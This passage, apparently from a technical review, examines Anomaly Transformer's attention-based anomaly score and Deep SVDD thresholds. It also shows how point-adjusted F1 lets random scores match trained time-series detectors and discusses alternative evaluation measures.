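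A more direct remedy is to measure distances on normal data not used in training. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) ignores R and uses a secondary dataset to set Deep SVDD's threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) leaves the detector unchanged and tests each alarm statistically against an independent set of normal examples. Both approaches use normal data that could have gone into training, which is a problem when data are scarce. The Epilepsy dataset, for example, has only 275 series in four classes. If 20 normal series were held out, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5% would mean that only one of them had triggered an alarm.

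## Anomaly Transformer and its attention-based score

Deep SVDD reduces each window to a single distance. Anomaly Transformer gives every time point its own score, based on the point's reconstruction error and on how the network distributes its attention from that point over the rest of the window. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Transformer*, introduced the method and reported a higher F1 than 15 other detectors on all five of their main datasets. (The first author is not the Xu who wrote DeepOD.)

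A Transformer is a network built from layers of self-attention. To update its representation of one time point, a layer takes a weighted average of information from all the points in the window, with weights that add up to 1. Xu and colleagues argue that these weights should differ between normal and anomalous points. A normal point resembles points throughout the window, such as those at the same phase of earlier cycles. An anomaly is rare, so it resembles little in the window except its immediate neighbours, which probably belong to the same anomaly. Its attention weights should therefore be concentrated on nearby points.

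### Prior association, series association and discrepancy

To measure this concentration, each layer computes two sets of weights for every time point i. The first, the prior association, is a bell curve centred on the point itself:

P_ij = exp(−|j − i|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|k − i|² / 2σᵢ²)

The network computes the width σᵢ from the data, so the width can vary from point to point. In the released code, which the Korean blog post *Anomaly Transformer(3)* quotes and annotates, σᵢ can only range from about 0 to 2 time steps. Even at the maximum width, about 98% of the prior lies within four steps of the point, in a 100-step window.

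The second set, the series association, is ordinary self-attention:

S_ij = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors of length d that the network computes from its representations of points i and j. The series association carries information to the next layer, and the prior is used only for comparison with it.

The association discrepancy is the distance between the two, averaged over the L layers:

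AssDisᵢ = (1/L) Σₗ [KL(Pᵢ‖Sᵢ) + KL(Sᵢ‖Pᵢ)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖S) = Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ/Sⱼ), is zero when the distributions P and S are identical. KL(P‖S) and KL(S‖P) generally differ, so Xu and colleagues add them.

For example, suppose the middle point of a five-point window has a prior of (0.05, 0.24, 0.42, 0.24, 0.05). If the point attends equally to all five points, with weights of 0.2, the discrepancy in that layer is 0.59. If its weights are (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10), the discrepancy is 0.08. A low discrepancy indicates an anomaly, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

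### Training in two opposing directions

Xu and colleagues wanted training to widen the gap between normal and anomalous points. The simplest loss to minimise, the reconstruction error minus λ times the discrepancy, would reward attention to distant points. But the network could also raise the discrepancy by shrinking σ until the prior became a spike on the point itself, which would make the prior meaningless.

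Their minimax strategy avoids this with two losses. Each treats one of the two associations as a constant, by stopping the gradient that would otherwise change it:

- Minimise phase: ‖X − X̂‖² + λ Σᵢ AssDisᵢ, with S held constant. The prior moves towards the current attention weights.
- Maximise phase: ‖X − X̂‖² − λ Σᵢ AssDisᵢ, with P held constant. The attention weights move away from the prior, towards distant points.

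X is the window, X̂ is its reconstruction, and λ is 3 in all the main experiments. The released code computes both losses from the same pass through the network, adds their gradients and takes a single step, although the word "phase" suggests separate steps.

The maximise phase pushes each point's attention towards more distant time steps, and the reconstruction error limits this shift. A normal point can be reconstructed from similar points far away with little added error, but reconstructing an anomaly depends on its neighbours, so more of its attention should stay nearby.

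Xu and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the average attention that anomalous points give to adjacent points by the average for normal points. After training for reconstruction alone, the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.15 on the five datasets, so ordinary attention barely shows the predicted pattern. Maximising the discrepancy directly gave ratios of 1.04 to 1.27, and the minimax strategy gave 1.43 to 2.64. Most of the difference therefore comes from training on the discrepancy. Because these are ratios of averages, the attention values of individual normal and anomalous points could still overlap heavily.

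### A score that depends on the rest of the window

The anomaly score multiplies the reconstruction error by a weight that is larger for points with a lower discrepancy:

sᵢ = wᵢ × ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖², where wᵢ = exp(−AssDisᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−AssDisₖ)

The weight is a softmax over the points in the window, so the weights in every window add up to 1. A later design, *Mamba Adaptive Anomaly Transformer with association discrepancy for time series* (2025), keeps the same formula.

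An invented example with windows of four points shows the consequences. Windows A and C are normal, and all of window B is anomalous.

| Window | Reconstruction errors | Discrepancies | Softmax weights | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (normal) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5, 5, 5, 2 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.87 | 0.004, 0.004, 0.004, 0.087 |
| B (anomalous) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.075, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 |
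| C (normal) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 |

Every point in B has the same low discrepancy as the last point in A and three times its error, yet that point in A has the highest score. A threshold of 0.08 would flag that point and miss the whole anomaly. Reconstruction error alone would separate the anomalous points perfectly, with an AUC of 1, while the combined score has an AUC of 28/32, or 0.875.

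A softmax depends only on differences within the window. If all four discrepancies in B rose from 2 to 5, the scores would not change. The score therefore discards the overall level of the discrepancy, which would identify a window that is anomalous throughout. It works better for a short anomaly in an otherwise normal window, because the softmax then divides the weight between anomalous and normal points.

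With 100 points, the range is much wider. If all the discrepancies are equal, each weight is 0.01, and a point with an error of e scores 0.01e. If one point has a far lower discrepancy than the rest, the same error there scores nearly e. A gap of 4.6 between that point and the other 99 gives it half the weight. The PaddleTS library's version of the model also has a temperature setting for the discrepancy terms, with a default of 50. If this multiplies the discrepancy before the softmax, a gap of 0.09 has the same effect.

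The validation scores that Xu and colleagues report split into two widely separated groups. On MSL, a dataset of telemetry from a Mars rover, 11,537 scores are at most 0.01 and 119 are above 0.1, with only eight in between. The 11,664 validation points make about 117 windows of 100, so there is roughly one high score per window. PSM, a server dataset, has 269 high scores and 265 windows, and SMAP, a satellite dataset, has 305 high scores and 270 windows. The ratio is lower on the other two datasets, with about one high score for every two windows on SMD and one for every seven on SWaT.

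These totals don't show how the high scores are spread over the windows, but they fit an explanation that the user guanwei49 gave in *Caution* (subeom527, 2024), a discussion on the code's public page. According to guanwei49, the softmax gives at least one point in nearly every window a far higher score than the rest, so the detector is likely to flag something in each window, even if the window contains no anomaly.

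### A preset share of alarms

Xu and colleagues label a point anomalous if its score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that a proportion r of the validation points scores above it. They used an r of 0.1% for SWaT, 0.5% for SMD and 1% for the other datasets. They chose these values from the validation scores, without labels, by measuring what share of points fell in the upper group. If that group exists because one point dominates the scores in each window of 100, the 1% reflects the window length rather than how common anomalies are.

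The Anomaly Transformer paper also tests fixed thresholds in the gap between the two groups of scores, using 0.1 for SMD, MSL and SWaT and 0.01 for SMAP and PSM. F1 barely changed on SMD but fell from 0.941 to 0.903 on SWaT. The paper favours flagging a set proportion of points, because an organisation can match that proportion to the number of alarms its staff can handle. This is a reasonable way to plan a workload, but the detector will also flag about the same share of points in a period with no faults.

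In the paper, the validation data are separate from the test data, and only the test data have labels, but the released code appears to differ. The training code in *Anomaly Transformer(3)* stops training based on losses on an object named `test_loader`. In the discussion that subeom527 started, cooma04 reported that the data-loading code makes the validation set identical to the test set for every dataset except SMD. PaddleTS describes its ratio setting as the proportion of anomalous data in the training and test sets, and its threshold function takes the training data and a second dataset reserved for setting the threshold.

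The released code most likely pools the training and test scores and flags the top fraction r. Flagging a fixed share of scores requires no labels, contrary to Cooma04's objection that the threshold uses the test labels. But it does require the test data in advance, which a live monitor does not have.

### Published results

The five main datasets come from computer servers, spacecraft and a water treatment plant. In each, the share of anomalies in the test data is much higher than r.

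| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Test points | Anomalous share | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | Servers at an internet company | 38 | 708,420 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| PSM | Application servers at eBay | 25 | 87,841 | 27.8% | 1% |
| MSL | Mars Science Laboratory rover | 55 | 73,729 | 10.5% | 1% |
| SMAP | Soil-moisture satellite | 25 | 427,617 | 12.8% | 1% |
| SWaT | Water treatment plant | 51 | 449,919 | 12.1% | 0.1% |

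Xu and colleagues used non-overlapping windows of 100 points and trained a network with three layers and eight attention heads for at most ten passes through the training data. All the results below use point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous segment as detected if any point in it is flagged. The detector cells give precision, recall and F1. The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its precision and recall and the share of points that are anomalous.

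| Dataset | Deep SVDD | Anomaly Transformer | Implied FPR of Anomaly Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 0.785 / 0.797 / 0.791 | 0.894 / 0.955 / 0.923 | 0.5% |
| PSM | 0.954 / 0.865 / 0.907 | 0.969 / 0.989 / 0.979 | 1.2% |
| MSL | 0.919 / 0.766 / 0.836 | 0.921 / 0.952 / 0.936 | 1.0% |
| SMAP | 0.899 / 0.560 / 0.690 | 0.941 / 0.994 / 0.967 | 0.9% |
| SWaT | 0.804 / 0.845 / 0.824 | 0.916 / 0.967 / 0.941 | 1.2% |

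Anomaly Transformer had an average F1 of about 0.95, compared with 0.81 for Deep SVDD. The strongest earlier detector in the comparison was THOC, the multi-centre relative of Deep SVDD, which averaged 0.880. Most of Anomaly Transformer's lead over Deep SVDD comes from recall, which point adjustment raises. On MSL, the two have nearly the same precision.

The recall figures measure the share of anomalous points that lie in segments with at least one flag, not the share that the detector flagged individually. On PSM, 27.8% of test points are anomalous, so a detector that flags 1% of all points can catch at most 3.6% of the anomalous ones, yet the published recall is 98.9%.

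Point adjustment doesn't change predictions on normal points, so it doesn't distort the implied false-positive rates. On four datasets these rates are close to r, as expected if the threshold carries over from validation to test data. On SWaT, the detector flagged about 1.2% of normal points, twelve times the intended 0.1%. Because 88% of the SWaT test points are normal, that is nearly 5,000 false flags.

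Xu and colleagues also tested Anomaly Transformer on two collections of single-variable series. On NeurIPS-TS, an artificial dataset with five types of anomaly, it had the highest F1, at 0.713. On the UCR collection of 250 series, each with exactly one anomalous segment, its F1 was 0.841, against 0.616 for Deep SVDD. Its recall on UCR was 99.6%, but precision was 72.8%.

### What the ablations measured

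The paper's ablations remove or replace one part of the method at a time. The results are average F1 scores over the five main datasets, again after point adjustment.

| Variant | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer, reconstruction error only | 0.766 |
| Anomaly Transformer, reconstruction error only | 0.762 |
| Anomaly Transformer, softmax weight only | 0.916 |
| Softmax weight plus reconstruction error | 0.823 |
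| Full score, σ fixed at 1, discrepancy maximised directly | 0.791 |
| Full score, learned σ, discrepancy maximised directly | 0.875 |
| Full score, learned σ, minimax training | 0.950 |

The new training does not improve the reconstruction error as an anomaly score. Nearly all the improvement comes from the softmax weight, which reaches 0.916 on its own. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the discrepancy identifies anomalies. But the weight is also the part of the score that can produce a dominant point in every window, and point adjustment favors flags spread over many windows. The ablations don't separate these explanations, because no variant keeps the discrepancy without the softmax and none has a result without point adjustment.

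The SMAP results suggest that a few segments can strongly affect F1. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a power law, which also peaks at the point itself, lowered recall on SMAP from 99.4% to 58.2% and F1 from 0.967 to 0.713. Four other variants and Deep SVDD had a recall of 56% to 58%. This gap would make sense if SMAP had a few very long segments in which a detector flags either at least one point or none. On the other four datasets, the power law lowered F1 by no more than 0.053.

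Other settings mattered less. Results were stable for λ between 2 and 4, and a network with one layer did almost as well as one with three. The model can fail if the window is too small for the attention weights to form a useful pattern.

### ROC curves from seven thresholds

The paper also gives ROC curves for Anomaly Transformer and three other detectors on the five main datasets, and Anomaly Transformer has the highest AUC on each. Xu and colleagues drew the curves from seven values of r: 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 30%. These values skip the range between 2% and 10%, where many detectors' curves bend, and stop at 30%.

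Much of each area comes from a single point on the ROC curve. If a curve has only one such point, joined by straight lines to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), the area under it is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. The last column gives this area, calculated from the published recall and the implied false-positive rate in the main results.

| Dataset | Published AUC, Deep SVDD | Published AUC, Anomaly Transformer | AUC from the main threshold alone |
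|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 0.965 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| PSM | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| MSL | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| SMAP | 0.904 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SWaT | 0.871 | 0.988 | 0.978 |

The last column uses recall after point adjustment, and its values are all within 0.012 of the published AUCs. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they applied point adjustment to the curves, but this agreement suggests they did, and the rerun described below makes the AUCs very hard to explain any other way.

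Point adjustment has the same effect as giving every point in an anomalous segment the segment's highest score. The area under the adjusted ROC curve therefore measures how often a segment's highest score exceeds the score of a random normal point, with longer segments counting more. Without adjustment, the area measures how often a random anomalous point outscores a random normal one. When segments are long, a segment's highest score tends to exceed a single normal point's score even if the scores are random.

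So the curves can show whether a detector raises at least one flag in most anomalous segments while flagging few normal points. That is useful to an operator who has time to investigate every alarm. The curves can't show whether scores are higher inside anomalies than outside them, or how early in a segment the first flag comes.

A detector with a higher AUC can still make worse decisions. On MSL, Deep SVDD had a higher AUC than the reconstruction-based detector BeatGAN (0.976 against 0.970) but a lower F1 at the chosen threshold (0.836 against 0.875).

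### Reruns without point adjustment

In *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, Gim and Min (2023) ran the authors' released code with its default settings on three of the datasets. For each scoring rule, they used the threshold that gave the best result.

| Dataset | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without it | F1 from flagging every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.943 | 0.191 | 0.19 |
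| SMAP | 0.882 | 0.227 | 0.23 |
| SWaT | 0.917 | 0.217 | 0.22 |

With point adjustment, the rerun came within 0.025 of the published F1 on MSL and SWaT and within 0.085 on SMAP, so it seems to have reproduced the model reasonably well. Without point adjustment, no threshold gave a higher F1 than flagging the entire test set. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the anomalous share, and the last column follows from this formula. Random scores had exactly the same unadjusted F1 as the model on all three datasets.

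This also limits the unadjusted AUC. If F1 never exceeds 2π / (1 + π), TPR is at most π + (1 − π) × FPR at every threshold, so the AUC is at most the area under that line, (1 + π) / 2. If Gim and Min's search covered all thresholds, the AUC of the same scores was at most about 0.55 on MSL and 0.56 on SMAP and SWaT. The published figures are 0.981 for MSL, 0.994 for SMAP and 0.988 for SWaT.

The SWaT data do contain detectable anomalies. USAD, an autoencoder-based detector, reached an F1 of 0.739 without point adjustment in the same tests, but only 0.548 with it. Anomaly Transformer therefore ranks above USAD when point adjustment is used, but far below it otherwise.

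Gim and Min then tried rules between these extremes. One, PA%K, adjusts a segment only if the detector flags a minimum share of its points, which they set at 20%. Anomaly Transformer scored 0.190 on MSL, 0.410 on SMAP and 0.217 on SWaT, below random scores on all three. Their own rule accepts a single flag but reduces the credit for each step of delay. At 10% per step, Anomaly Transformer scored 0.377, 0.352 and 0.123, again below random scores. Gim and Min conclude that it finds many segments but flags few points in each, often late. Isolated high scores at roughly regular intervals would produce the same pattern.

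These results measure the complete score, not the association term alone, and the evidence on that term is less formal. In the discussion started by subeom527, guanwei49 reported that performance fell significantly without the softmax, and that flagging one point in every 100 gave very good results after point adjustment. Cooma04 reported good results from a network with random, untrained weights. Neither user gave figures, but anyone with the released code can repeat the tests.

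The Anomaly Transformer paper defends the scoring rule by arguing that one alert is enough in practice because it draws an operator's attention to the whole segment. Subeom527 summarises a later reply from the research team as saying that the adjustment is widely accepted in the field and useful in industry. The argument about operators has some force, since a person who responds to the first alarm does not need a second. But it assumes that operators would investigate the false alarms too, and it does not address the fact that the model's unadjusted F1 equals that of flagging everything.

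### Later versions

Other implementations change details that affect the score. The *Layer 1* documentation page for PyOD, a widely used Python library for anomaly detection, lists Anomaly Transformer as experimental. Users can import it directly, but the library's automatic engine does not yet select it.

Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.ts_anomaly_transformer* gives each attention head one σ for all time points, whereas the original Anomaly Transformer computes a separate σ for each time point. In the original's training, the prior moves towards the attention weights, but in PyOD's code both the prior and the attention weights move to increase the discrepancy between them. This is close to the direct maximisation that Xu and colleagues warned would shrink σ and make the prior meaningless. Poor results from PyOD's version would therefore not be evidence against the published method.

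PyOD also uses overlapping windows, with a stride of 1, and averages each point's scores. A point that dominates one window may have little weight in the next, so averaging should soften the effect of the softmax. Coulaud and colleagues recommend that papers on reconstruction-based detectors specify the window length, the stride and how they combine overlapping scores. This advice matters more for Anomaly Transformer, because the choice of window changes both the error and its weight.

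*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying that a neural network was trained as its developers claim, trains an Anomaly Transformer on successive snapshots from a training run and sets a percentile threshold. It describes the discrepancy as small for snapshots that resemble their neighbours and large for those that do not. In the original method, by contrast, anomalies have the smaller discrepancy, and a softmax of the negative discrepancy gives them more weight. If *SciCheck*'s code followed its description but kept the original formula, the softmax would lower the scores of the snapshots that the framework is meant to catch.

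## Random scores that match trained detectors after point adjustment

Anomaly Transformer's high published scores depend on point adjustment, which most papers on deep detectors had adopted by 2021. Under this rule, random anomaly scores match or beat the best trained networks on several standard benchmarks.

### One alert per incident

The point-adjustment rule comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*. (This Xu wrote neither DeepOD nor Anomaly Transformer.) They monitored business figures such as page views and orders at a large internet company. Operators there did not need a separate alert for every minute of an incident, so the researchers accepted an alert anywhere in an anomalous segment, "if the delay is not too long".

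Point adjustment credits a detector with every point in an anomalous segment if it flags at least one of them. The 2018 paper illustrates the rule with ten readings, six of them in two anomalous segments of three. The detector flags two points in one segment, none in the other, and two normal points. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/6, for an F1 of 0.40. Adjustment counts the missed point in the partly flagged segment as detected, which raises precision to 3/5, recall to 3/6 and F1 to 0.55.

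Xu, Chen and colleagues also reported the delay before each alert, but point adjustment sets no limit on that delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example with a seven-point anomaly, where adjusted recall is 1 whether a detector flags the first three points or three later ones.

### Why the rule rewards noise

Suppose that a detector ignores its input and gives each point an independent random score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of d, each point has a probability d of staying below it. The detector misses a segment of L points only if all of them stay below, which has probability d^L. The expected values are therefore

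adjusted recall = 1 − d^L

FPR = 1 − d

The false-positive rate does not depend on L, because adjustment never changes the prediction at a normal point. The table uses expected counts for a stream of 10,000 readings with one anomalous segment of 500 (5% prevalence) and a threshold of 0.99.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 5 | 497 |
| False positives | 95 | 95 |
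| Recall | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

About five random flags land in the anomalous segment, and under point adjustment any one of them is enough for all 500 points to count as detected. Each of the 95 false alarms still counts as only one false positive.

Random scores reach a higher F1 after point adjustment when the anomalous segments are longer. At 5% prevalence and the best threshold for each length, their F1 is 0.37 with segments of 10 points, 0.77 with 100, 0.92 with 500 and 0.99 with 5,000. The best F1 is lower when anomalies are rarer, falling to 0.66 for 500-point segments at 0.5% prevalence.

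When segments differ in length, the long ones dominate adjusted recall, because a random detector is more likely to hit them and a hit adds more true positives. *Reward Once, Penalize Once* (Doshi, Abudalou and Yilmaz, 2022) gives the formula: at threshold d, a segment of M points adds M × (1 − d^M) expected true positives. With one segment of 900 points, ten segments of 10 points and a threshold of 0.99, adjusted recall is 91%, although the random detector finds on average two of the eleven incidents.

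Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, first argued that random scores can do well under point adjustment. The recall formula in their main text wrongly multiplies d^L by 1/prevalence. With a threshold d of 0.99, a segment length L of 100 points and 5% prevalence, it would give an impossible recall of −6.3. Their appendix has the correct formula, and the error does not affect their experiments.

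### Seven detectors and three baselines

Kim and colleagues compared seven published detectors with three baselines that had learned nothing:

- random scores between 0 and 1
- the size of the input window, ‖w‖²
- the reconstruction error of an untrained network

They used SWaT, MSL, SMAP and SMD, which also appear in the Anomaly Transformer paper, and WADI, which contains data from 123 sensors and actuators in a small-scale water distribution network. For each detector, they took the best published or officially reproduced score, and ran the public code where no score existed. Every result uses the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test labels. Each cell below gives F1 with point adjustment, followed by F1 without it.

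| Detector or baseline | SWaT | MSL | WADI | SMD | SMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD (paired autoencoders) | 0.846 / 0.791 | 0.927 / 0.211 | 0.429 / 0.232 | 0.938 / 0.426 | 0.818 / 0.228 |
| DAGMM (density in an autoencoder) | 0.853 / 0.550 | 0.701 / 0.199 | 0.209 / 0.121 | 0.723 / 0.238 | 0.712 / 0.333 |
| LSTM-VAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.805 / 0.775 | 0.678 / 0.212 | 0.380 / 0.227 | 0.808 / 0.435 | 0.756 / 0.235 |
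| OmniAnomaly (variational autoencoder) | 0.866 / 0.782 | 0.899 / 0.207 | 0.417 / 0.223 | 0.944 / 0.474 | 0.805 / 0.227 |
| MSCRED (convolutional autoencoder) | 0.868 / 0.662 | 0.775 / 0.199 | 0.346 / 0.087 | 0.389 / 0.097 | 0.942 / 0.232 |
| THOC (several learned centres) | 0.880 / 0.612 | 0.891 / 0.190 | 0.506 / 0.130 | 0.541 / 0.168 | 0.781 / 0.240 |
| GDN (learned graph of sensors) | 0.935 / 0.810 | 0.903 / 0.217 | 0.855 / 0.570 | 0.716 / 0.529 | 0.708 / 0.252 |
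| Random scores | 0.969 / 0.216 | 0.931 / 0.190 | 0.965 / 0.109 | 0.804 / 0.080 | 0.961 / 0.227 |
| Input size | 0.873 / 0.781 | 0.812 / 0.239 | 0.694 / 0.353 | 0.896 / 0.494 | 0.675 / 0.229 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 / 0.789 | 0.427 / 0.236 | 0.695 / 0.331 | 0.893 / 0.466 | 0.699 / 0.229 |

After point adjustment, random scores had the highest F1 on four of the five datasets, though on MSL they led USAD by only 0.004. On the fifth, SMD, three trained detectors beat them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SMD's low share of anomalies and its shorter anomaly segments, which average 90 points, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets. Without adjustment, random scores did about as well as flagging every point.

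Doshi and colleagues got a similar result by flagging points at random, each with a probability of 1%. The adjusted F1 was between 0.934 and 0.985 on five datasets, higher than Deep SVDD's on all five and higher than Anomaly Transformer's on four. Random scores did much worse in Gim and Min's tests, with an adjusted F1 of 0.453 on SWaT. A detector that hits every anomalous segment gets this F1 if it also flags a third of normal points, so their search for the best threshold probably missed the high thresholds at which random scores do well.

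Kim and colleagues also checked whether F1 with adjustment tracks F1 without it, using five detectors and the three baselines. On SWaT, the Pearson correlation was −0.59 and the Kendall rank correlation was 0.07. On WADI, they were 0.41 and 0.43. With only eight points, the random scores have a large effect. Without them, the Pearson correlations calculated from the table are 0.23 on SWaT and 0.95 on WADI. So on WADI, the adjusted score ranks the other seven systems sensibly and fails badly only on the random scores. This is still a serious failure because a trained detector can also produce scattered flags, and the adjusted score can't show whether the detector's rank comes from those flags or from skill at finding anomalies.

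### Why an untrained network does fairly well

Random scores do badly without point adjustment, but the other two baselines do not. On SWaT, the untrained network reached an unadjusted F1 of 0.789, higher than that of five of the seven trained detectors.

Kim and colleagues built it from two small recurrent layers, with random weights close to zero. Its output ŵ is therefore close to zero whatever the window w contains, and its reconstruction error is

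‖w − ŵ‖² ≈ ‖w‖²

The network in effect measures the magnitude of its input, so the two baselines have nearly the same unadjusted F1 on every dataset. If a fault drives a sensor to an unusually large value, the input window has a large magnitude and gets a high score.

Only 9 of the 35 unadjusted results for trained detectors exceed both these baselines. Five of the nine are on SMAP, where the baselines are barely better than flagging everything. GDN has the best record, with a clear lead on WADI (0.570 against 0.353). Kim and colleagues write that GDN exceeded the baselines on all datasets, but their table shows that it did not on MSL.

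Many of the labelled anomalies in SWaT have large values, so a detector can find most of what a trained network finds without any knowledge of normal behaviour over time. An F1 of 0.78 on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful. On MSL, no system in the table scores above 0.24, so the data may be too hard or the labels too coarse for point-by-point scoring to distinguish between detectors. MSL's training data also contain unlabelled anomalies.

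Window length also affects the F1 of the input-size baseline. On SWaT, WADI and SMAP, it dipped and then rose as Kim and colleagues lengthened the window. A longer window is more likely to include an extreme reading, which raises the score of the whole window. A detector with a long window should therefore have to beat a baseline with an equally long one.

Sarfraz and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, also found that simple baselines match or beat leading deep detectors. They distilled trained networks into linear models that performed about as well.

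The same thing happened in *PISCES* (2026), a study of the solar wind that scored nearly three million one-hour windows. Eleven trained autoencoders had a mean AUC-PR of 0.306. Four untrained copies averaged 0.337, and the mean square of the standardised inputs, which requires no network, reached 0.341. In the two untrained copies that were checked, the output had less than 0.5% of the input's energy, compared with 96.4% for a trained network.

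But training did help in other ways. At thresholds set on validation data, the trained networks caught 20% of catalogued events, compared with 10% for the untrained ones, though they also raised 2.6 times as many separate alarms. When the researchers weakened the connections that let the network copy its input straight to its output, the mean AUC-PR of the trained networks rose to 0.376. They thought of this change after seeing test results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new data.

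### PA%K

Kim and colleagues wanted to keep some form of adjustment. In SWaT, some points labelled anomalous look more like normal data than like other anomalies, and it seems harsh to penalise a detector for missing them. They proposed PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. This is the same as ordinary point adjustment when K is 0 and no adjustment when K is 100.

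To flag more than 20% of a long segment, random scores have to flag roughly 20% of all points, including the normal ones. The false alarms then ruin precision. For the earlier example of a 500-point segment at 5% prevalence, the best F1 that random scores can reach is approximately:

| K | 0 | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of random scores | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

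Users of the method have to choose K themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing a higher value when the labels are reliable, or avoiding the choice by taking the area under the curve of F1 against K. On SWaT, this area was 0.88 for a trained autoencoder and 0.41 for random scores.

Researchers use very different values of K. Gim and Min set it at 20%, while *Federated Low-Rank Koopman Learning for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection in IoT Systems* (2026) uses 1% in one setting and 10% in another. The paper presents the 1% version as a remedy for the credit that a single lucky flag earns. The remedy is weak, as the table shows, and it has no effect on segments of fewer than 100 points, where one flagged point is already more than 1%.

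A high K can underrate a useful detector. Gim and Min constructed a detector that raises a single alarm as soon as an anomaly starts, which is close to what an operator wants. Its F1 was 0.933 with point adjustment and 0.222 with PA%K at 20%. Another detector, which caught the anomaly much later but flagged more of it, scored 0.933 with PA%K. PA%K measures how much of an incident a detector flags, which may matter little to someone who acts on the first alert.

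### Counting incidents instead of points

The original aim of point adjustment is sound. A 500-minute incident is one incident, so a detector that flags it promptly has succeeded even if it flags only one minute of it. Without adjustment, that detector's recall on the incident would be 0.2%.

Point adjustment checks whether the detector found an incident, but scores the result with a point-level F1. A single detected incident can therefore count as hundreds of correct points, while a false alarm still counts as one point. "Reward Once, Penalize Once", by Doshi and colleagues, proposes counting each detected incident once and each false alarm once.

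*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) points out that an event-wise F-score rewards a detector for flagging the entire test set if the score counts any unbroken run of flags as one false positive. The paper's alternative, the composite F1, combines the share of incidents detected (event recall) with the share of flagged points that are anomalous (precision). A detector that flags one point in every incident and nothing else would get a perfect score. In the example of 10,000 readings, random scores would have an event recall of 0.99 but a precision of 0.05, for a composite F1 of about 0.1.

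The composite F1 ignores detection delay, although the original argument included a condition on it. Doshi and colleagues set a maximum tolerable delay and count an alarm as correct only if it comes within that time after an incident begins. They then measure precision against average delay. This suits an operator well, provided the labels mark the start of each incident accurately.

### Adjusted F1 in 2025 and 2026

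Researchers still report adjusted F1, although the criticism is now widely known. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, describes adjusted F1 as the default "for years" and the newer measures as today's standard, but practice varies a good deal between papers. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* that researchers working on time-series foundation models (large pretrained models for many kinds of series) were still using point adjustment.

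*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports the best adjusted F1 simply as "F1", along with versions that require a detection within five time steps. Other papers report both adjusted and unadjusted F1, including *COMET* (2026); *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which adds the area under the PA%K curve; and *GT-PSSM* (2026), which treats the unadjusted score as primary. Some papers do not use the adjusted score. *RATFM* (2025) omits it because it often inflates recall, *CALAD* (2026) omits it and includes random scores among its baselines, and *CAAD* (2026) excludes methods that rely on it from its comparison.

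The effect that Kim and colleagues found also appears in *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an autoencoder that uses estimated causal links between sensors. On MSL, random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.874, higher than the autoencoder's 0.857. Without adjustment, the autoencoder had the higher F1, at 0.351 against 0.199. The paper also compared it with a plain autoencoder on 81 separate spacecraft channels, measuring its gain on each channel by adjusted F1 and by VUS-ROC, a ranking measure that tolerates small timing errors. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.02, so the adjusted score gave almost no indication of where the causal links improved the ranking.

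*Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a survey from October 2026, strongly advises against adjusted F1 and recommends using several measures together because the field has not agreed on a single replacement.

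## Detectors tested on held-out classes and held-out datasets

Point adjustment affects only streams. When a detector scores whole series, each series counts once, so one lucky flag cannot count as hundreds of correct detections. The results then depend heavily on where the OOD series come from. Gungor and colleagues hold out classes within each dataset, and their average AUCs are not far above chance. Lunardi and colleagues take the OOD series from other datasets, and most of their detectors have AUCs around 0.9 or higher. They also report a measure at a fixed threshold, and the best detector by that measure is sometimes not the best by AUC.

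### Half the classes held out

The 13 *TS-OOD* datasets are all multivariate and have between 4 and 39 classes. Gungor and colleagues train a network to tell the ID half of a dataset's classes apart, which requires class labels that Deep SVDD does not need. They then compute anomaly scores from the trained classifier in three main ways:

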